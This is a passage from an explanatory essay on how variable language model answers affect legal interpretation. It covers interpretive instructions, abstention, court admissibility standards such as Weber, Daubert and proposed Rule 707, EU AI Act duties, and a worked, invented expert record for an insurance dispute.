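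Mixing models still reduces the overlap in errors. On mathematics and science problems, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. The 0.68 correlation is compatible with the vote calculation, which treats runs as independent, because that calculation is for one fixed question, where runs in new chats are independent. Errors are correlated across many questions because a model that tends toward the wrong answer on a question has that tendency in every run.

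### Telling the model how to read

Courts limit disagreement partly through rules of interpretation, such as the rule that words have their ordinary meaning. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether similar instructions make models agree. Five open models judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each of 56 rules, adapted from those Anthropic wrote to govern Claude's behaviour. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the five verdicts, which is 0.72 bits for a 4–1 split and 0.97 bits for 3–2. Each model always chose its likeliest answer, so the figures reflect disagreement between models, not between runs.

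The researchers then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told all the models to follow one of 12 interpretive approaches. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 replies.

| A reply must... | No approach | Ordinary meaning | Lowest of the 12 | Highest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
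| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Nearly every approach reduced the disagreement, but most of it remained. Telling the models to use ordinary meaning, the standard Newsom applied, lowered entropy by 7% to 27%. The best approach varied from rule to rule. Treating a list as excluding whatever it leaves out worked best for the rules on equality and human control but made no difference for the rule on caution.

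An instruction can also change the verdict. The same model often reached opposite conclusions when told to read a rule narrowly by its words and when told to read it broadly by its purpose. Suppose the trampoline model answers "covered" in 10% of runs when told to read narrowly and in 95% when told to read broadly. Stability rises from 70% to 90% or 95%, but the person who writes the instruction largely determines the verdict.

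He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules, and measured how much 12 readings of each version, one per approach, differed. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. Another rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewritten rule only forbids promoting or condoning them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. This is a substantial change in meaning, although most of the seven people who compared the two versions didn't see one. A reply that gives a cake recipe arguably breaks the original rule, because it doesn't oppose anything, but it clearly complies with the new one. Since few conversations concern torture, this change may well account for most of the new agreement.

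A cruder rewriting method turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every reply include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. The new requirement is easy to check but has almost nothing to do with the original rule. Rewriting suits the people who draft a text, provided someone checks the result. An insurer could test the word "landscaping" on several models before it sells the policy, but a court can't rewrite Snell's policy after the accident.

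### Handing the rules to a program

Another way to get repeatable answers is to let the language model read the contract only once. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes a system in which a model translates a contract into a network of formal rules. For each later transaction, a small language model picks the relevant clauses and supplies the facts, and an ordinary program works out the result, which is always the same for the same clauses and facts.

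The system was right on 99.5% of 400 simulated transactions under four commercial contracts. Three leading models that reread the contract for every transaction scored between 58% and 83%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The gap was widest for a transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, where the system scored 98% and the models 22% to 46%. Both of the system's errors came from the small language model, which once chose the wrong clause and once left out facts. Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that makes the system. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the contracts are confidential.

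These contracts mostly require calculations from prices, dates and weights. A word like "landscaping" is harder, because translating it requires choosing a meaning. If the trampoline model translated Snell's policy, it might write a rule that covers any change to the visible features of land, and every later trampoline claim under that policy would succeed. A second translation might have produced the opposite rule. The chance outcome of one translation would then affect thousands of claims, but their results would show no variation. The formal rule at least puts the choice in writing, where a lawyer can find it and object.

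### Information or defect?

Some lawyers think variation can be useful, although all these methods treat it as a fault. In *Can AI Really 'Interpret' the Law?*, Janeček proposes that lawyers write the competing interpretations themselves and use a model's probabilities to rank them. For the rule "no vehicles in the park", one interpretation might ban all motorised transport and another everything on wheels except wheelchairs. The model would help to evaluate these readings but would not decide between them. Newsom also treats the spread as evidence in his comparison with a population of speakers. On this view, reporting only that the vote came out as "covered" omits the most useful result, which is that the clause may be unclear. That result could decide the case in a state that resolves ambiguity in favour of the policyholder.

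The opposing view is that a verdict that depends on chance is arbitrary, which is why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare models with a judge who tossed a coin. On this view, two policyholders with the same clause and the same facts should get the same answer. This is plainly right for calculations, because an invoice has one correct total and any other answer is wrong.

Whether the spread of answers on a word like "landscaping" is useful depends on what the spread measures. The temperature setting alone can change it. If the verdict is the first token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 strengthens a 70–30 lean about as much as taking the majority of five answers does, but the clause is no clearer. The split can also be far from human opinion, as GPT-4's was on the sculptor's cracked bath. Janeček accepts that a probability is relative to a particular model, and suggests building models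 of how a particular community or period used words. A split that hasn't been compared with people's answers is evidence about the model, but only weak evidence of what the text means.

Letting one random draw decide a claim is arbitrary, and making the model deterministic doesn't fix that. Suppose a model gives "covered" a probability of 0.95 under one policy and 0.51 under another. At temperature zero, it would answer "covered" every time under both, and readers couldn't tell from the answers that the second was nearly a tie. Two policyholders with the same facts could also still get opposite answers because their lawyers used different wording.

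### Reporting, abstaining and referring

Reporting the split keeps the near tie visible and limits selective reporting. If the trampoline prompt came out 14–6 against coverage, the insurer would prefer to report only the majority verdict, and Snell would want the court to know about the other six runs. But readers may mistake the split for the probability that a verdict is legally correct.

A system can instead *abstain*, or give no verdict, unless enough runs agree. Suppose it answers only when at least 16 of 20 runs match. If each run has a 0.70 probability of returning "covered", the system would abstain in 76% of attempts and answer "covered" in the other 24%. At 0.80, it would answer 63% of the time. Whether a policyholder gets a verdict still depends on chance, although in most of these cases the verdict itself no longer does.

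Abstaining when runs disagree also misses errors that recur across runs. On the questions where Bahuguna's Qwen model answered most consistently, its majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. The spaceflight errors that Simpson and colleagues found recurred in every run, so no agreement threshold would have caught them. Agreement among different models isn't necessarily a better sign that an answer is right. In *LLMs as a Jury*, panels of different models were more accurate on competition mathematics than repeated runs of one model, but their level of agreement was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

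A court has to decide Snell's claim, so if the software abstains, a person must take over. Alshehri and colleagues tried an automated version of this. Three models reconsidered any question on which the panel had split 5–4, and their conclusions supplied two of the nine final votes. The score rose from 77 to 79 out of 82. A net gain can conceal new mistakes, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts *rescues*, where a change corrects a wrong answer, separately from *regressions*, where it makes a right answer wrong. A gain of two could mean two rescues, or four rescues and two regressions. Human reviewers need the same check, because they can overturn correct answers too. They should also see an analysis for each side, since a model can write a sound analysis for either.

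Sending a case to a person only when the runs disagree misses the errors on which all the runs agree. Suppose an insurer processes 1,000 claims, sends 200 to a person because the runs disagree, and accepts the other 800 automatically. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, 40 policyholders get a wrong decision that nobody reviews. A random check of 50 of the 800 would have a more than 90% chance of finding one or more of these errors, which would at least alert the insurer to the problem.

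## What do courts and regulators ask of such evidence?

An expert who brings a model's output to court has to satisfy a judge. Judge Jonathan Schopf considered such evidence in *In re Weber* (2024), which he decided in the Surrogate's Court, Saratoga County, a New York court that deals with wills and trusts. Susan Weber managed a trust for her nephew Owen, which held a house in the Bahamas until 2022. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 would have become in an index fund and cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. When he testified, he couldn't recall his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how it reaches an answer.

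Schopf himself entered the same question into Copilot on three court computers, asking what $250,000 in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and slightly over $951,000. He accepted that the differences were small, but thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability and accuracy into question.

The calculation has one correct result, so at most one of the three answers can be right, which supports his concern. But the differences between the answers are a poor guide to the size of the error. The answers imply yearly returns of 8.65%, 8.64% and 8.66%. If Copilot had assumed a return one percentage point too high each time, all three answers would have been about $130,000 too high and would still have agreed to within 0.3%. Repeating the calculation on a fourth computer would not have revealed such an error, but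 comparing the answers with the fund's published returns would have.

Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it replied that experts should always verify them. He took this as a sign that its developers recognise the need for human supervision. The reply is weak evidence, because a model can generate a cautious reply whether or not its calculations are sound.

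Judge Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that the court should examine it in a *Frye hearing*, which tests whether experts in the field generally accept the method. The result didn't depend on this part of the decision, because Schopf had already found Ranson's damages figures unreliable for other reasons, and the nephew had failed to prove that his aunt breached her duties. Ranson had started his calculation more than three years too early, left out the $485,000 from the actual sale, and skipped the standard analysis in his field because it cost too much. As a trial court's ruling, *Weber* doesn't bind other courts, but it shows what a judge may ask of an expert who has used a chatbot.

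### Acceptance and error rates

New York still uses the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires general acceptance in the relevant field. Ranson insisted that people in his field accept the use of Copilot for expert reports, but couldn't name a publication that said so. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court allowed software that analyses DNA. There, experts had explained the formulas at a full hearing and cited peer-reviewed articles.

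In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on sufficient facts, and results from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging a method. The factors are a guide rather than a checklist, and different measurements are relevant to different factors.

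| What the court asks | Evidence about a language model that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Can the method be tested, and has anyone tested it? | Ablations and factorial experiments with enough runs |
| Has it had peer review? | Published studies of the same task, ideally with the same model version |
| What is its known or potential error rate? | Share of wrong answers on similar questions with known answers |
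| Do standards control how people use it? | A fixed model version, prompt, settings and number of runs |
| Do experts generally accept it? | Use and criticism by others in the field, which no experiment on the model can replace |
| Does it rest on sufficient facts? (Rule 702) | The complete text the model received, including anything it retrieved |
| Did the expert apply it reliably here? (Rule 702) | Repeated runs and several wordings of the actual question |

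The error rate is the easiest factor to get wrong, because run-to-run variance looks like an error rate. Suppose a question has one correct answer and a model says "covered" with probability $p$. A single run is then wrong with probability $p$ or $1-p$, depending on which answer is correct. If $d$ is the chance that two runs disagree, the error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \;\geq\; \min(p,\,1-p) \;\geq\; p(1-p) = \frac{d}{2}$$

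For the trampoline prompt, $p$ is 0.7, so at least 30% of single runs are wrong, whatever the correct legal answer is. Across many questions, the average error rate is at least half the average rate at which two runs of the same question disagree.

The formula gives only a minimum error rate. On the split federal appeals, two runs of GPT-4o disagreed at most 23% of the time, so that minimum is at most about 12%, yet the model's answers differed from the courts' 46% of the time. Disagreement between runs can therefore be enough to reject a method, but a method whose runs agree may still have a high error rate.

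To estimate a model's error rate, an expert needs test questions that resemble the disputed one and have known answers. Claiming an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 different questions, not repeated runs of one, if the model gets them all right, or 93 if it gets one wrong. For an investment calculation, the known answers come from arithmetic. For the ordinary meaning of a word, they have to come from people, and for a contested legal outcome, it isn't clear that any exist.

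### Output without an expert

Rule 702 covers a witness who relies on software. It is less clear what happens when a party offers the output alone or through a technician who merely pressed a button. In 2025, the body that drafts federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 for this situation. As worded in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would require the court to find that "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert meets Rule 702's four requirements. The rule would exempt basic scientific instruments.

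Supporters say proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 closes a gap. The American College of Trial Lawyers, in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, argues that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Critics feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

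Others think the rule is unnecessary. The Justice Department believes that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the proposal addresses speculative future needs (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The American Bar Association also calls the rule redundant (LexVisio, 2026, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that "machine-generated", taken literally, would cover a computer printout, and that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence.

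The objection that the proposed rule is redundant is the weakest of these, because Rule 702 governs witness testimony and the disputed output comes without an expert. The objection to the wording is harder to answer. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) redrafted the proposed rule to cover "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition arguably still includes a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

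The redraft would ordinarily require an expert after all. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to get notice. The draft note that goes with it asks for much of what the earlier measurements provide:

- validation in circumstances similar to the case at hand
- whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and what records the system keeps
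- evaluation by people independent of the developer, and access for the opponent

The note adds that a court should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, but may accept it if validation studies show a low error rate. This exception is very important for commercial chatbots, because their companies withhold the weights that outsiders would need to trace an answer. The note attributes the difficulty of explaining such processes to machines that learn to program themselves, which doesn't accurately describe a language model. People write the training program, but nobody has worked out what most of the resulting weights do.

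Instead of publishing the redraft for comment, the committee decided to hear from technical experts first. At that hearing in October 2026, panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). In early November, officials were moving slowly toward shelving the judiciary's AI rules project, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. For now, a federal judge who receives a chatbot's answer without an expert must apply the existing rules.

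Ontario may move faster. A committee there has sent the Attorney General proposed rules that would require parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, as one of the drafters explains in Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). A party can supply the prompts but usually can't say much about how a company trained its model.

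### Experts' prompts and document review

A recent Texas lawsuit over a fatal explosion shows why lawyers want to see the prompts. An engineer whom 3M had hired as an expert turned over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history during his deposition, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) draws partly on the account of the opposing lawyer, who told the jury that AI had written 90% of the engineer's report. The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault. A prompt that names the desired conclusion does not test that conclusion, because the answer would probably be much the same whatever the facts were.

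The other case, *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, concerns *document review*, which means separating the relevant files in a large collection from the rest. The foundation's expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, used an AI tool to pick out potentially relevant documents from those the defendants had handed over. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the foundation to produce her prompts because the selection was part of her method. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision of its kind and says it has little support in precedent. The foundation objected, partly on the ground that an agreement between the parties protected such research material. The order was still on hold when Scarinci Hollenbeck wrote about it in December.

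Even if the order stands, Shell won't be able to reconstruct the selection from the prompts alone. The tool may pick different documents when the same prompt is run again, just as two runs on the same Italian tax judgments listed different issues. Shell would also need the model version, the settings and the list of documents the tool chose.

A court learns more about the quality of a document review from even a rough estimate of what the tool missed than from an explanation of why it chose each document. A lawyer can make that estimate by reading a random sample of the rejected documents. Suppose a tool keeps 5,000 of 100,000 documents, and 4,000 of the 5,000 are relevant. The lawyer reads 500 of the 95,000 rejected documents and finds that 5 of them, or 1%, are relevant. That suggests the tool rejected about 950 relevant documents, so it found 4,000 of about 4,950, or 81%. Because the sample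 is small, the 95% interval for this figure is wide, from about 65% to 93%.

### A judge's own research

None of these US tests applied to Newsom's thirty chatbot answers. Evidence rules govern what the parties offer to prove facts. Judges normally decide for themselves what a guideline or an insurance policy means, and they can consult books or websites to do so. The main safeguard was that Newsom published his question and all the answers, so critics could examine them. Schopf also published his results, but his opinion doesn't mention giving the parties a chance to comment on them before he ruled. With that chance, they could have pointed out that he had tested consistency, not accuracy.

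The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates software for judges. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. This category excludes administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, and tools that law firms use to sort their clients' documents. Because the category depends on a system's intended use, it clearly covers a research tool sold to courts. It is less clear whether it covers a general chatbot that a judge uses.

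Four of the Act's provisions bear on the measurements described so far.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | An appropriate level, with the measures used stated in the instructions | What level is appropriate for legal questions |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Consistent performance over the system's lifetime, and resilience to errors and inconsistencies | Whether the same question must get the same answer |
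| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Automatic records of events, generally kept for at least six months | Whether those records must contain the full prompt and answer |
| Explanation (Article 86) | For a person whom a decision significantly harms, a clear account of the system's role and the decision's main elements | How anyone would check that the account is faithful |

A supplier could meet the accuracy duty by publishing an average score, but a litigant can't tell from an average whether the answer in their own case was stable. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a court, since an appeal can easily begin later than that. A court that wants to check an answer later should keep its own copy of the complete text.

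Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to start. It postpones most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The duties for the listed high-risk uses, which include the judicial ones, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also reports. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it is unclear whether it has been in force since August 2026 or takes effect only when the definitions of high-risk systems it depends on do.

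### Decisions about a person

European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her information that suggested her credit was very good. It claimed the rest was a trade secret.

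In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically was entitled to a fuller explanation than she had received, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The full judgment, available on the free legal database BAILII, requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complex the software is. Sending her the algorithm or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand either. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

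"Actually applied" amounts to a requirement of faithfulness. If a language model made such a decision, its stated reasons would meet that requirement only if someone had shown that they matched what drove the result. The Court also suggested that the explanation could tell the person how much different data would have changed the outcome, which is what an ablation or a factorial experiment measures.

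The suggestion works well for a formula that always gives the same score for the same data. It is harder to follow when the result varies. Suppose a model refuses an applicant in 70% of runs at her present income, but would refuse her in 50% if her income were €300 higher. The company can tell her that the higher income would have lowered her chance of refusal by 20 percentage points, but not that it would have got her the contract. A regulator might reasonably conclude that a decision that needs this kind of explanation shouldn't depend on a single run.

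### A record for one expert report

Suppose that Snell's policy in the trampoline case doesn't define "landscaping" and that the court will hear expert evidence about how ordinary speakers use the word. An expert proposes to use a commercial language model. The record below is invented. Everything down to the fifth row is settled before the first run, as are the choice of influences and the accuracy check.

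| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is installing an in-ground trampoline "landscaping"? |
| Model | Name and dated version, temperature 1, no web search, standing instructions attached |
| Wordings | Ten, of which each side wrote five, with the exact text attached |
| Runs | 40 per wording, each in a new chat, spread over five days |
| Reading the answers | Each prompt asks for a last line of "yes", "no" or "unclear", a program counts these, and the expert saves every full text |
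| Answers | 264 yes, 116 no, 20 unclear |
| Share of yes, by wording | 45% to 85% |
| First influence: "landscaper" changed to "contractor" | Yes falls from 66% to 48% in 400 new runs |
| Second influence: sentence about the wooden cap deleted | Yes falls from 66% to 65% in 400 new runs |
| Accuracy check | The most common answer matched the survey majority in 110 of 138 other insurance scenarios |
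| Not examined | Weights, training texts, hardware, unannounced changes to the model, ordinary speakers' views on this trampoline |

The answer was yes in 66% of the 400 runs. Treating the runs as independent would give a margin of error of about 5 points. But the runs used only ten wordings, and the share of yes answers differed a good deal between them. Accounting for this gives a margin of nearly 10 points, which the report should state.

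The job title clearly affects the model's answer. The insurer can argue that the model infers the nature of the job from Snell's occupation, when the question is what he built. The wooden cap has no detectable effect, but the margin on that comparison is about 6 points, so the expert can't rule out a small effect. By choosing the two influences in advance, the expert also avoids the false positives from testing forty sentences and reporting the two with the largest effects.

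The accuracy check gives the court an error rate. The model disagreed with most respondents in 28 of 138 scenarios, or 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 28%. Always answering "covered" would have been wrong in 39% of them. The scenarios have been public since at least 2025, so the model may have seen them in training, and its error rate on new questions could be higher. A judge might well decide that a jury shouldn't hear evidence from a method that is wrong one time in five.

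Agreeing on all this beforehand makes prompt shopping (showing the court only the prompt that helped) much harder. Without an agreed plan, Snell's expert could have presented only the wording that gave 85% "yes", and the insurer's expert only the one that gave 45%, and each could have truthfully described 40 careful runs. Someone who needs only one favourable answer can often get it by rerunning the same prompt. If each run has a 29% chance of producing a "no", five runs will produce at least one "no" 82% of the time.

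Each item fixed in advance is one the expert cannot choose after seeing the results. Once the wordings and the number of runs are agreed, the expert cannot drop an unhelpful wording or stop as soon as the split looks good. The counting rule matters too, because counting the 20 unclear answers as yes would raise the figure from 66% to 71%.

A party could still test wordings in private and propose five that favour it. Because the other side writes the remaining five, this can bias only half of the record. The parties could also agree to use a model version released after they exchange wordings, so that nobody can test on it beforehand, though an earlier version may behave similarly. Otherwise the court can order the expert to disclose all earlier runs, as the magistrate judge did with Oreskes's prompts. The provider's logs could confirm that the disclosure is complete, but only for accounts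 the other side knows about.
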